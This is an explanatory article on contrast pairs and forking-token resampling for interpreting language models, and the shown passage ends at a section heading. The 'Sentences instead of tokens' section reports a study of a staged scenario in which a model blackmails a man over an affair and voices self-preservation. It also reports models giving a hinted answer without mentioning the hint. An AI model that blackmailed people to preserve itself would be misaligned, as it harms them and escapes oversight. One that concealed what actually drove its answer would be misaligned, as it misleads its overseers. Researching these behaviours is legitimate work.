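# Contrast pairs built from a language model's own likely continuations

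## What a contrast pair is and what each kind can show

A contrast pair is two cases that differ in one respect of interest and as little as possible otherwise. Researchers use such pairs to learn why a language model produced one piece of text and not another. They compare the scores that the model gives to possible next words in each case, or the intermediate numbers that it computes to get those scores. A researcher can write both cases by hand or take one from the model itself. The model computes a probability for every possible next word, so the likely words that it did not produce can serve as alternatives.

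### Probabilities, logits and activations

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens (the prompt), the model computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, give the example "The Space Needle is located in the city of", which GPT models reliably complete with "Seattle". To produce a longer text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again.

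Before it arrives at probabilities, the model computes a raw score for each token, the logit, which can take any value. A last step (the softmax) turns logits into probabilities that sum to one. If z(a) is the logit of token a, then its probability is p(a) = exp(z(a)) / S, where S is the sum of exp(z) over the whole vocabulary. S is the same for every token, so it disappears when one probability is divided by another:

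log( p(a) / p(b) ) = z(a) − z(b)

The right-hand side is the logit difference. A value of zero means the two tokens are equally likely, and each additional unit multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.7.

The model computes its logits in layers. At each token position it holds a vector, a long list of numbers that initially represents the token and its place in the sequence. Each layer adds to that vector through attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and a small network (the MLP), which works on each position separately. The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model on which much of this research began, has twelve layers with twelve attention heads each. The logits for the next token come from the last layer's vector at the last position. Because that vector is a sum of everything the layers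 added, and the step from vector to logits is close to linear, researchers can split a logit difference into contributions from separate parts of the model.

### Why subtraction helps

A single activation carries many kinds of information. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The activations reflect that the sentence is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence states a location. If a researcher switches off part of the model and it no longer produces "Rome", that part could have handled any of these.

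A second prompt, "The Louvre is in", has the same language and form as the first but a different landmark, so any difference between the two runs has to do with the landmark. An Italian version of the first prompt keeps the landmark and changes the language. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" reveals the part of the model that determines which fact about the Colosseum to retrieve.

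The same cancellation happens among the outputs. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Some parts of the model raise the logit of "Mary" only because a first name fits there, and they raise the logit of "John" by about as much. Their contribution nearly cancels when one logit is subtracted from the other.

However, subtraction removes only what is the same in both cases. An unnoticed difference in length or wording stays in the result alongside the intended one, so the two cases should differ as little as possible.

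### Three kinds of pair

A token pair consists of one prompt and two candidate next tokens, and comparing their scores takes only one run of the model. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) calls the token that the model chose the "target" and the token it is compared with the "foil". A continuation pair consists of one prefix followed by two different continuations, and the model runs on each. A prompt pair consists of two prompts that differ in a few tokens, and the model runs on both.

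| Kind of pair | Example | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token pair | "The capital of Australia is", with "Canberra" against "Sydney" | What in the prompt or the model favours one token over the other? |
| Continuation pair | "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney, which" | What does the model compute differently once the text has taken one course or the other? |
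| Prompt pair | "The capital of Australia is" and "The capital of France is" | How does this change in the prompt alter the output, and through which activations? |

Yin and Neubig make a similar distinction between two kinds of explanation. A contrastive explanation uses a token pair: it keeps the input fixed and states why the model predicted the target instead of the foil. A counterfactual explanation requires a prompt pair because it changes the input until the foil becomes more likely.

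Any of the three kinds of pair can be hand-designed or model-derived. In a hand-designed pair, a researcher writes both sides or generates them from a template. In a model-derived pair, the alternative side comes from the high-probability outputs of the model under study. Model-derived prompt pairs take more work because a model's next-token probabilities provide continuations of a prompt, not alternative prompts.

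### A worked example

Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.62 after "The capital of Australia is", "Sydney" 0.27 and "Paris" 0.0004. All the numbers in this example are invented. The logit difference between "Canberra" and "Sydney" is log(0.62/0.27), or about 0.83. Between "Canberra" and "Paris" it is log(0.62/0.0004), or about 7.35.

Suppose also that only two words in the prompt matter, "Australia" and "capital", and that their contributions to each logit simply add up:

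| Source | Canberra | Sydney | Paris | Canberra minus Sydney | Canberra minus Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Australia" | 6.50 | 6.90 | −0.60 | −0.40 | 7.10 |
| "capital" | 3.00 | 1.77 | 2.75 | 1.23 | 0.25 |
| Total | 9.50 | 8.67 | 2.15 | 0.83 | 7.35 |

Nearly all the evidence for "Canberra" over "Paris" comes from "Australia", because both cities are capitals and "capital" hardly separates them. When the foil is "Sydney", most of the evidence from "Australia" cancels, because Sydney is also Australian and is better known. What remains in Canberra's favour comes from "capital". The model, prompt and answer are the same in both comparisons, but changing the foil changes the question from which country the prompt is about to which of that country's cities is its capital. The claim that "Australia" was the decisive word is therefore true only of the comparison with "Paris".

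The two foils also differ in how likely the model is to produce them. With these probabilities, it would write "Sydney" more than one time in four and "Paris" once in 2,500. "Sydney" is therefore a model-derived foil, whereas a researcher would have to supply "Paris".

Real models show something like this additive pattern. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied how Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, completes short factual prompts. Some attention heads respond mainly to the subject of the sentence and push up facts about it whether or not the prompt asks for them. One such head retrieves many facts about a country, including its currency and cities. Other heads respond mainly to the relation. Given "has the capital city", they push up many capitals at once, by about the same amount whichever country the prompt names. For Germany, the subject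 heads would also favour wrong answers such as "Rhine" and "BMW", and the relation heads would also favour "London", "Rome" and "Canberra", so only "Berlin" would get support from both groups.

Attention heads do not divide as neatly as the table's two rows suggest. Chughtai and colleagues also found mixed heads that draw on both subject and relation, and their preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. But the evidence can shift with the foil even without a clean division. Yin and Neubig saw this shift in GPT-2 with the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", where "dog" was evidence for "barking" over "crying" and "stop" was evidence for "barking" over "walking".

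A foil can also hide part of the behaviour. In the sentence about Mary and John, the model has to work out that a name should come next, and then which name. The difference between the two names isolates the second step, and Chughtai and colleagues object that research built on this measure left the first unexplained. They accept that the narrower question is valid if researchers state what they have left out. Similarly, contrasting "Canberra" with "Sydney" cannot explain why the model expected a city.

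### Before and after the divergence

Continuation pairs are limited because these models process text from left to right, so the activation at a position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it. In Meng and colleagues' formula, attention at position i uses only the previous layer's vectors at positions 1 to i.

If two texts share their first twenty tokens, their vectors at those twenty positions are identical before the first layer, because the tokens and their positions are the same. The first layer's attention then has the same inputs at each of these positions, so it gives the same result for both texts. So does the MLP, which works on one position at a time. The vectors are therefore still identical after the first layer, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer. *RadixMLP* (2026) relies on this argument to save computation when many texts in a batch begin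 alike. The argument does not apply to models such as BERT, in which attention runs in both directions.

Where a contrast pair diverges depends on its tokens, which can differ even where the words look the same. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) compares medical questions with and without a list of multiple-choice options at the end, and reports a check of the tokens in all 60 pairs. In two Gemma 3 models, the case description split into the same tokens in both versions of every pair. Qwen3-8B's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, merged the final question mark with the line breaks after it in one version but kept it separate in the other, so the two versions diverged one token earlier than the text suggested.

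In the Australian example, the activations at "is" are the same in the run that continues with "Canberra" and the run that continues with "Sydney", so their difference is zero at every layer. These activations give "Canberra" a probability of 0.62 and "Sydney" a probability of 0.27. A program that draws the next token at random according to these probabilities will write "Canberra" in about 62 runs out of 100 and "Sydney" in about 27. Studying the model can explain why "Canberra" was more likely, but the random draw determines which of the two appears in any single run.

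The activations in a continuation pair differ from the first differing token onwards. The difference contains the identity of the word and whatever the model computes from it, such as an expectation of what comes next or perhaps a sign that the statement is false. Researchers can use this difference to study the effects of the choice, including its effects on later text. For example, once "Sydney" appears, the model may go on to mention the harbour. Researchers also train probes (small classifiers that read a property off the activations) on pairs of this kind, such as texts that end in "yes" and "no", or in "A" and "B". But the difference cannot have caused the model to choose "Sydney", because it first appears after that choice.

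A researcher looking for causes has to examine the moment before the choice or change something earlier. A token pair allows the first, because both logits come from the same activation at "is". The researcher traces the gap between them back to words in the prompt or to parts of the model. A prompt pair changes an earlier word. If "France" replaces "Australia", the activations differ from that word on, before the model gives any answer. The researcher can then copy an activation from one run into the other and see whether the answer changes, a method called activation patching.

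Prompt pairs are selective in the same way as foils. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts will find the parts of the model that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not those that register a political leader or determine that the answer should be a country, because those parts would do the same in both runs. They also warn against relying on the logit difference alone. If a patch reduces the gap between "Canberra" and "Sydney" from 0.83 to zero, the logit for "Canberra" may have fallen or the logit for "Sydney" may have risen. Indiscriminate damage to the model also moves the gap towards zero, because it makes all tokens more equally likely. They advise checking the two answers separately.

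### The hand-designed tradition

Most well-known contrast pairs are designed by hand, a practice that comes from linguistics, where a minimal pair sets an acceptable sentence beside an unacceptable one. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) describes a standard English collection for testing language models this way. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim", and a model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. Sentence probability also depends on length and on how common the words are, so the two sentences in a pair have equal length (counted in vocabulary entries) and differ in at most one entry. Linguists wrote the templates and a script filled them in. When twenty people judged samples from every set, their majority verdict agreed with the intended answer 96.4% of the time. This much control makes the sentences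 somewhat artificial. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises them for low structural diversity and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues concede that the script produces oddities like "Sam ran around some glaciers", but reply that the oddity cancels out because both members of a pair are equally odd.

The sentences about Mary and John come from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object. They used 15 templates, 100 English first names and a short list of places and objects. Each name, place and object is a single token, so positions line up from one sentence to the next. Across 100,000 sentences, the correct name's logit exceeded the other's by 3.56 on average, a probability ratio of roughly 35 to 1. They compared these sentences with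 variants that swapped the names or replaced them with random ones. Because each variant changes one thing, they could separate the effects of the repeated name's identity and its position, two signals that a group of attention heads uses to steer the model away from that name. Position mattered more, with a weight of 2.31 in the logit difference against 0.99 for identity. Such precision is hard to get without templates. The task is still a standard test. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the benchmark tasks on which teams compared their methods, with a fixed alternative input for every sentence.

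In CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 records by Meng and colleagues, the alternative is a false fact, for instance that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. They built it to test whether a method can edit what a model has stored. Earlier tests often used false facts that were already likely under the model, which made the edit too easy, so Meng and colleagues chose ones that start with low scores compared to the truth. This suits a test of editing, but as foils such facts resemble "Paris" more than "Sydney", and a contrast with them can miss what determines which of its likely answers the model gives.

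A study can also use both hand-designed and model-derived pairs. For a study where people had to guess GPT-2's next word, Yin and Neubig assembled twenty pairs of easily confused words. They took ten from BLiMP and picked the other ten by a confusion score, which adds up the probability that the model gives to one word at places where a corpus of ordinary text has the other.

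## Finding the point where the text could have gone another way

Yin and Neubig's confusion score covers a whole corpus. To explain a single answer, a researcher has to find the places where the model could plausibly have written something else and where the difference would have mattered. An answer of 200 tokens has 200 candidate places, but most are useless, because either the model gives nearly all its probability to one token or it has several likely tokens that all lead to the same ending.

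### Entropy and margin

Two measures cost nothing extra, because the model computes the necessary probabilities anyway. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability at a position:

H = − Σ p(w) log p(w)

The sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. H is zero when one token has all the probability. Two tokens at 0.5 each give H = 0.69, while tokens at 0.9 and 0.1 give H = 0.33. The margin is the probability of the most likely token minus that of the second most likely, so it is 0 in the first example and 0.8 in the second.

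Work on training models to reason often uses entropy to find the points where a text could have gone another way. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) uses the name "forking tokens" for the minority of tokens with high entropy. Many of these are connecting words such as "wait", "however" and "because". *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats every position above an entropy threshold as a "decision point".

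Neither entropy nor margin depends on what comes later in the text. Suppose that after "Sydney is a very" a model gives "big" a probability of 0.48 and "large" 0.47. Entropy is high and the margin is almost zero, but the rest of the text will probably be the same either way. A few tokens later the model may give 0.9 to "so" and 0.1 to "but", and "but" may lead to the opposite conclusion. A search by entropy would rank the choice between "big" and "large" above the choice between "so" and "but".

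*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares high-entropy tokens with "planning tokens", which set the strategy of a solution. Most planning tokens were among the top 30% by entropy, but fewer than 10% of the high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Many of the rest only varied the phrasing or a detail of a calculation. Filtering by entropy would therefore keep most of the strategic choices, but it would also keep, on average, more than nine other tokens for each one.

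High entropy can also mean that the context gives little information about the next token. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) found in *The Direction of Ignorance* that when the context is uninformative, models fall back on how common each token is in ordinary text, where punctuation marks and articles are the most common. At such a position, a comma and "the" may be the top candidates only because they are frequent. According to *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers still disagree about whether high-entropy tokens mark genuine forks or only uncertainty.

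Signals that take little compute to obtain, such as the model's confidence, can still help narrow down where to look. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) describes a method that uses confidence to decide where to branch. On problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, 83% of the branching points came right after or in the middle of a key reasoning step, often at small symbols such as "x" or "=". But even a token in the middle of an important equation may have no alternative that changes the answer, and finding out requires letting the model continue from the alternatives.

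### Resampling from every position

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked systematically for points where a text could have gone another way. They call a token a forking token if replacing it with another likely token leads to a very different outcome, regardless of its entropy. For example, a model asked for the current British head of state may write "The current year is" and continue with "2021", which leads to Queen Elizabeth, or "2024", which leads to King Charles. They considered only likely alternatives because a word like "coconut" could derail almost any story if forced into it, but the model would hardly ever write that word there itself.

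Their procedure has four steps:

1. Generate a base text by taking the likeliest token at every position, and record the probabilities of the other tokens.
2. At each position, cut the text just before the token there and append in turn each token to which the model gives at least 5%, up to ten of them.
3. From each of these beginnings, let the model write 30 endings, drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities.
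4. Reduce each ending to an outcome, for instance the letter of a multiple-choice answer. A second model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, read the answers off the endings.

The share of endings that reach each answer is the outcome distribution. For token w at position t, with n endings, it is

o(t, w) = (1/n) Σ R(s)

where R(s) is a list with a one for the answer that ending s reaches and zeros for all other answers. Averaging over the possible tokens, each weighted by its probability, gives the outcome distribution for the position as a whole:

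o(t) = Σ p(w) o(t, w)

In an invented example, "2024" has a probability of 0.7 and leads to King Charles in 90% of endings, while "2021" has a probability of 0.3 and leads to him in 10%. The overall probability of King Charles at this position is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. Bigelow and colleagues also weighted each sampled ending by its own probability. A plain average doesn't need this weighting, because likely endings already appear more often in the sample.

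A contrast pair requires two tokens at the same position with very different values of o(t, w). These tokens form a token pair, and with their endings they form continuation pairs.

Bigelow and colleagues used two statistical methods to search for forks. One looks for sudden changes in o(t) along the base text. They reduced o(t) to a single number, its distance from the outcome distribution at the start, and fitted a series of straight lines with jumps between them. If at least one jump was more than nine times as probable as none, they counted the text as having a change point. The software tended to report false jumps in texts where the outcome hardly changed, because it rescales small fluctuations to fill the full range. To reduce these errors, they adjusted its noise setting and added a little random noise to the data.

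The other method, survival analysis, asks how likely the model was to leave the course of the base text. At each position, the hazard h(t) is the total probability of the alternatives whose outcome distribution differs from that of the original token by more than a threshold. The chance of getting through the whole text without such a turn is

survival = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

Small hazards add up over many positions, so a hazard of 1% at each of 200 positions gives a survival of 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 0.13. The formula printed in the paper is one minus the product of the hazards, which would stay close to one in this example. The paper's survival curves fall along the text, so the intended formula is presumably the standard one used above.

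The two methods pick out different texts, with almost no correlation between the number of change points and survival. A short derivation shows why. Let w* be the token in the base text. Once the model has written w*, the outcome distribution is o(t, w*). Before that it was a mixture of o(t, w*) and the distribution after the other tokens, o(t, rest), so the jump is

o(t, w*) − o(t) = (1 − p(w*)) × (o(t, w*) − o(t, rest))

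If w* had a probability of 0.9 and every alternative would have reversed the answer, writing w* changes the answer's probability by only 0.1. A search for jumps will probably miss this fork, even though it would make an excellent contrast pair. Comparing the alternatives directly will find it.

The same formula casts doubt on some of the detected change points. Bigelow and colleagues tested whether forks are just places where an improbable token changed the direction of the text, and found almost no relation. The slight correlation went the other way, and many of the strongest change points were at high-probability tokens. But a token with a probability of 0.95 can move the outcome by at most 0.05, so a change point there must be small, a few positions out of place, or the result of noise. The finding still counts against using a token's improbability as a shortcut for finding forks.

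### What GPT-3.5 did

Bigelow and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that has long been superseded, using about 30 questions from each of seven tasks. The survival figures use a distance threshold of 0.6, which is a large shift. Moving from an even split between two answers to 85% against 15% is a distance of just under 0.5.

| Task | Texts with a change point | Mean survival |
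|---|---|---|
| Tracking whether a coin is heads up | 0% | 0.20 |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 30% | 0.33 |
| School mathematics (GSM8k) | 27% | 0.18 |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 43% | 0.13 |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% | 0.26 |
| Writing a story with one of two endings | 7% | 0.27 |

Some forks occur where one would expect. In one HotpotQA question, the model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia" and the distribution collapsed to Mia Sara, who was born on the same day in 1967. The top answer's probability was about 40% at the start of the text and nearly 100% at the end, so a confidence estimate taken at the end would not have revealed the fork.

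Other such points are less obvious. In a GSM8k problem, the outcome depended on whether the model opened a bracket after "weekly consumption" or continued with "by". The bracket led mostly to $3,528, and "by" mostly to $504. The correct answer, 21, had been the most likely outcome at the start but disappeared partway through.

A genuine fork can also explain little. In the last-letter task, the outcome often stayed uncertain until the model wrote the answer. A pair built at that point contrasts two answers but does not show what earlier text favoured one of them. The coin task is harder to interpret because the outcome was nearly fixed from the first token in most texts, yet average survival was only 0.20. Rare alternatives may have accumulated over the text, but chance differences between batches of 30 endings could also add to the hazard.

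### Pivotal tokens

When the correct answer is known, a researcher can track the probability that the model will reach it. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft language model, describes a search for "pivotal tokens", which sharply raise or lower that probability. A program estimates the probability at a given point by having the model complete the text many times from there and counting how often the answer is correct.

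The report illustrates the idea with a mathematics problem that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, solved in 31% of attempts. After each token of one solution, the model produced 529 new completions. The token "negative" turned probable failure into probable success, although its probability was only 0.31, against 0.66 for "product". Later the token "(a)", with a probability of 0.12 against 0.88 for "(b)", lowered the chance of success again. Many other tokens were less likely than "negative" but were not pivotal. The entropy at the choice between "(a)" and "(b)" was only about 0.37 nats, roughly half that of an even split between two synonyms.

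Checking every token is expensive, so the search divides the text recursively:

1. Estimate the probability of success before and after a stretch of text.
2. If the two estimates differ by less than a set gap, discard the stretch.
3. Otherwise divide it and repeat the procedure on each part.
4. If a stretch is down to one token and the gap is still there, keep that token as pivotal.

In a text of 200 tokens with one pivotal token, repeated halving finds it in eight rounds. Each round needs one new estimate, at the midpoint, and the two ends need one each, so the search takes about ten estimates instead of 200. But it can miss pivotal tokens. If one token raises the probability of success and a later one lowers it by as much, as "negative" and "(a)" nearly could, the probability is the same at both ends of a stretch containing them, and the search discards that stretch. The search is certain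 to find every pivotal token only if the probability of success moves more or less steadily in one direction.

Phi-4's developers built the search for training. They took the text up to a pivotal position and paired a token that raises the probability of success with one that lowers it, both drawn from the completions already sampled. They then trained the model to prefer the better token. The training round that used these pairs had about 250,000 samples, mostly from mathematics, coding and multiple-choice questions. The developers kept only questions that the model answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time, because very easy and very hard questions have few pivotal tokens.

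A pivotal token need not be an error, so finding one is different from finding the first wrong token in a failed answer. In one of the report's examples, the model could solve an equation by cross-multiplying or by multiplying both sides by each denominator separately. Both methods are valid, but the model succeeded more often with the first. The measure also misses tokens that move the model from one wrong answer to another, because the probability of success doesn't change. A full outcome distribution would show the shift.

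### Sentences instead of tokens

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, so resampling every token becomes impractical. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, resampled whole sentences instead. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect text for each problem. The texts averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

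For each sentence they generated 100 endings that keep it and 100 in which the model writes a new sentence in its place. They compared the two sets of answers by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for distributions p and q is

D(p, q) = Σ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) )

with the sum over all answers a. It is zero when the distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. Here p is the distribution after the new sentence and q the one after the original.

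Synonyms are a problem for whole sentences too, because the new sentence often repeats the old one in other words. Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept only endings whose new sentence differed in meaning. They used an embedding model to turn each sentence into a vector, and counted a new sentence as different if its similarity to the original was below the median for all sentence pairs in their data. They call the resulting divergence "counterfactual importance". The filter removes some of the 100 endings, so the estimate is noisier than one based on all 100.

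Sentences that set out a plan or went back on an earlier step had the highest counterfactual importance. An older test, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer at once, gives higher scores to sentences that carry out calculations. The two tests gave different results when the model was asked how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model counted four binary digits for each of the five hexadecimal digits and was heading for an answer of 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three. In its thirteenth sentence, the model set out to convert the number to decimal first, and its chance of a correct answer rose steeply from there. The older test missed this because it made the model answer before it had done the conversion.

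Another difficulty is that the model may drop an idea and then come back to it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, studied this in a staged scenario in which a model can blackmail a man called Kyle over an affair. They resampled a sentence and, whenever its content reappeared later, resampled again at that point. They call the number of interventions needed to keep the content out its "resilience". They then recalculated the sentence's importance using only endings in which that content never appeared.

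All types of sentence seemed about equally important for the decision to blackmail on the simpler measure, but plans stood out on the stricter one. Statements about self-preservation had a divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003 on the stricter measure and disappeared after one to four interventions. However, the stricter measure selects endings by what happens later in them. A text in which the plan never returns may have taken a different course for some other reason, and the measure would still count the difference as an effect of the missing sentence.

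Deleting a step without resampling what follows gives even weaker results. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), experiments that altered one step and left the rest of the chain in place revealed little about that step's importance, because the model could recover the correct answer from the other steps. Resampling has a similar limit when the model is strong. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a model that evaluates a logical expression and reaches the right answer from any point in its reasoning. No single step then changes its chance of success, even if the answer depends on work done in those steps. These measures are most informative on problems that the model solves only some of the time.

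Some texts have no single point where they could have gone another way. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they chose one text in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the opening sentences of each text into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. A pair built at any one of these sentences would capture only a small part of the effect.

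### What a search costs

Take an answer of 200 tokens, with five likely tokens at each position (counting the original) and 30 endings for each:

200 × 5 × 30 = 30,000 endings

If endings average 100 tokens, the model has to generate three million tokens. Bigelow and colleagues reported about one million tokens per base text, or roughly $2 at GPT-3.5 prices. The model generates less text than in this example when positions have only one or two tokens above the 5% threshold.

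Thirty endings are still few. If a token leads to a given answer half the time, the standard error of the estimated rate is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.09

The standard error of the gap between two such tokens is √2 times as large, about 0.13, so a gap of 0.2 is only about one and a half standard errors. Two tokens that both have a true rate of 0.5 would show a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. Comparing each original token with its four alternatives makes 800 comparisons, so chance alone could produce about 120 apparent forks. The real number would be lower, because rates near zero or one vary less from sample to sample, but a list of gaps above 0.2 would still contain many false ones.

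With about 100 endings per token, a researcher would detect a true gap of 0.2 in roughly four cases out of five at the usual 5% level. The whole text would then require 100,000 endings. A two-stage approach needs fewer endings. The researcher uses the first 30,000 as a rough screen, then draws 200 new endings for each side of the 20 most promising pairs. This adds 8,000 endings and reduces the standard error of each gap to 0.05. The second round needs new endings because the largest gaps in the first round are partly due to chance.

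Bigelow and colleagues found nearly the same number of change points with 10 to 20 endings as with 30. This supports using smaller samples to count change points across a text, but not to measure the gap between two particular tokens.

Other designs need fewer endings for the same 200 tokens:

| Search | Calculation | Endings |
|---|---|---|
| Every likely token at every position | 200 × 5 × 30 | 30,000 |
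| Every likely token at every fourth position | 50 × 5 × 30 | 7,500 |
| Every sentence, at about 29 tokens each | 7 × 2 × 100 | 1,400 |
| Recursive division with one pivotal token | 10 × 30 | 300 |

The recursive search takes the least compute, but its estimates are noisy because each is based on 30 endings. A chance difference between two estimates can make it search a stretch of text without a fork, and a chance match can make it discard a stretch that contains one.

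In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the variation along a text is noise. They resampled answers to 100 multiple-choice questions from two eight-billion-parameter models, generating 1.77 billion tokens. With hundreds of endings per position, the outcome distribution became smooth except at a few sharp forks. Noise fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of endings, as expected from random sampling. Many of the small jumps in an analysis with few endings per position are therefore sampling noise, not signs that the model is sensitive to every token.

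Neighbouring positions mostly have the same outcome distribution, so endings sampled at one can help estimate the distribution at another. The method in *Forking Fast* first locates the sharp changes, then averages over neighbouring positions between them. With resampling at every fourth token, this made 30 endings per position about as accurate as 100 without smoothing, and five as accurate as 25. Near forks, the average error rose from 0.07 with resampling at every fourth token to 0.16 at every sixteenth, where the analysis effectively missed the fork.

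Smoothing was slightly worse than using the raw data at the largest forks, where the outcome shifted by more than 0.2 between neighbouring positions. These forks are where a researcher looking for pairs would most want smoothing to help. Smoothing also estimates the average over all tokens at a position, so comparing two particular tokens still requires generating endings for each. The results come from short answers and small models. An AI agent carried out the research and drafted the paper under human direction.

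Researchers can sometimes reuse complete answers instead of resampling. Tran, Yao and Yu (2025), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, arrange a group of answers to the same question as a tree that branches wherever answers diverge. The value of a beginning is the share of correct answers among those that start with it. For example, if eight answers start with the same words and then split into a branch of five with four correct and a branch of three with one correct, the branches have values of 0.8 and 0.33. Training with this method gave better results than updating only high-entropy tokens on all six benchmarks and for both model sizes, which is indirect evidence that outcomes carry information that entropy lacks. The tree is less useful for finding pairs because few answers share a long beginning word for word, so most branches occur early and their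 values are estimated from only a few answers.

Macar and colleagues found another way to spread the computation across many texts when they studied how a model screens job applicants. They generated 500 chains of thought for each of eight prompts and resampled only once from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences into 32 clusters and measured how much the rate of "yes" decisions changed, on average, after a sentence from each cluster. Remarks that a candidate's earlier job was more senior, for example, lowered that rate. These averages show which kinds of statement tend to sway the model, but they do not locate the fork in any single text. Researchers may eventually predict forks from a model's activations without sampling any endings.

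## Choosing the alternative and checking the pair

Once a researcher has chosen a position, one side of the pair is the token the model wrote there. The other side, called the foil, could be any of tens of thousands of other tokens in the vocabulary. The foil determines which question the researcher can answer with the pair, so the researcher needs a rule for choosing it and a way to check the choice.

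### From a wrong answer to a token pair

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed such a rule in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* to study wrong answers on four benchmarks. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions such as "do not use commas", GAIA2 tests whether it can carry out tasks with simulated apps, MATH contains mathematics problems, and EvalPlus contains programming problems. Most of the answers came from Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters, while those for GAIA2 came from the larger Qwen3-4B. Both models always chose the most likely next token.

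The target is the first token at which an answer goes wrong. Four other language models (GPT-5.2, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2-Thinking) each received the prompt and the answer with its tokens numbered, and identified the first wrong token. For GAIA2, this meant the first token committing the agent to an action that makes the task unachievable, such as the start of the wrong tool's name. If at least two of the four models agreed, people checked the chosen token and corrected it where necessary.

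| Benchmark | At least two agree on the exact token | At least two agree within three tokens | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 74.3% | 89.2% | 7.7% |
| MATH | 56.0% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| EvalPlus | 57.4% | 86.7% | 7.1% |

People approved between 86% and 97% of the proposals that met the looser standard, again allowing a difference of three tokens, so the method finds the right stretch of text quite reliably. But a token pair needs the exact position, because three tokens earlier the model is choosing among different alternatives. On MATH and EvalPlus, getting that position right depends a good deal on the human correction.

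Tan and colleagues call the foil a "contrast token" and look for it in three places:

1. They go through the model's ten likeliest tokens at the position and take the highest-ranked one that puts the answer back on a correct course.
2. If none of the ten does, they look at the ten likeliest tokens of a stronger model from the same family, for instance Qwen3-1.7B in place of Qwen3-0.6B.
3. If that also fails, a person supplies a suitable token. Where several would do, the person takes the one that the original model ranks highest.

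Only the first step is certain to produce a model-derived pair, because a foil from the stronger model or a person may be a token that the original model would almost never write.

In one IFEval case, Qwen3-0.6B had to write a Japanese itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas. It began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then added a comma, which is the target. The foil is "and". In an EvalPlus case, the model had to list the even digits between two numbers a and b, given in either order. After "range" it wrote "(a", which fails when a is the larger number. The foil is "(min", the start of an expression that puts the smaller number first.

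Most failures did not yield a pair that met all the conditions, which include a minimum logit difference of 1:

| Benchmark | Clean pair | Text never ended | No target found | No foil found | Logit difference too small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 20.8% | 17.3% | 0% | 67.3% | 1.9% |
| GAIA2 | 17.0% | 12% | 5% | 68% | 0% |
| MATH | 40.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 37.7% | 13.3% |
| EvalPlus | 19.6% | 0% | 43.3% | 36.8% | 0% |

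The published figures do not add up exactly (the IFEval row totals 107%), so they show only roughly where cases drop out. The lack of a valid foil, which Tan and colleagues name as the main cause, accounts for the most losses on three benchmarks. On EvalPlus, they lost more cases because they could not identify the target than for lack of a foil.

The surviving cases are failures in which one token was decisive and a single substitution could repair the answer, so they are not a random sample of failures. Answers that go wrong through several small misjudgements tend to drop out, and Tan and colleagues leave these to future work.

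### The recovery test

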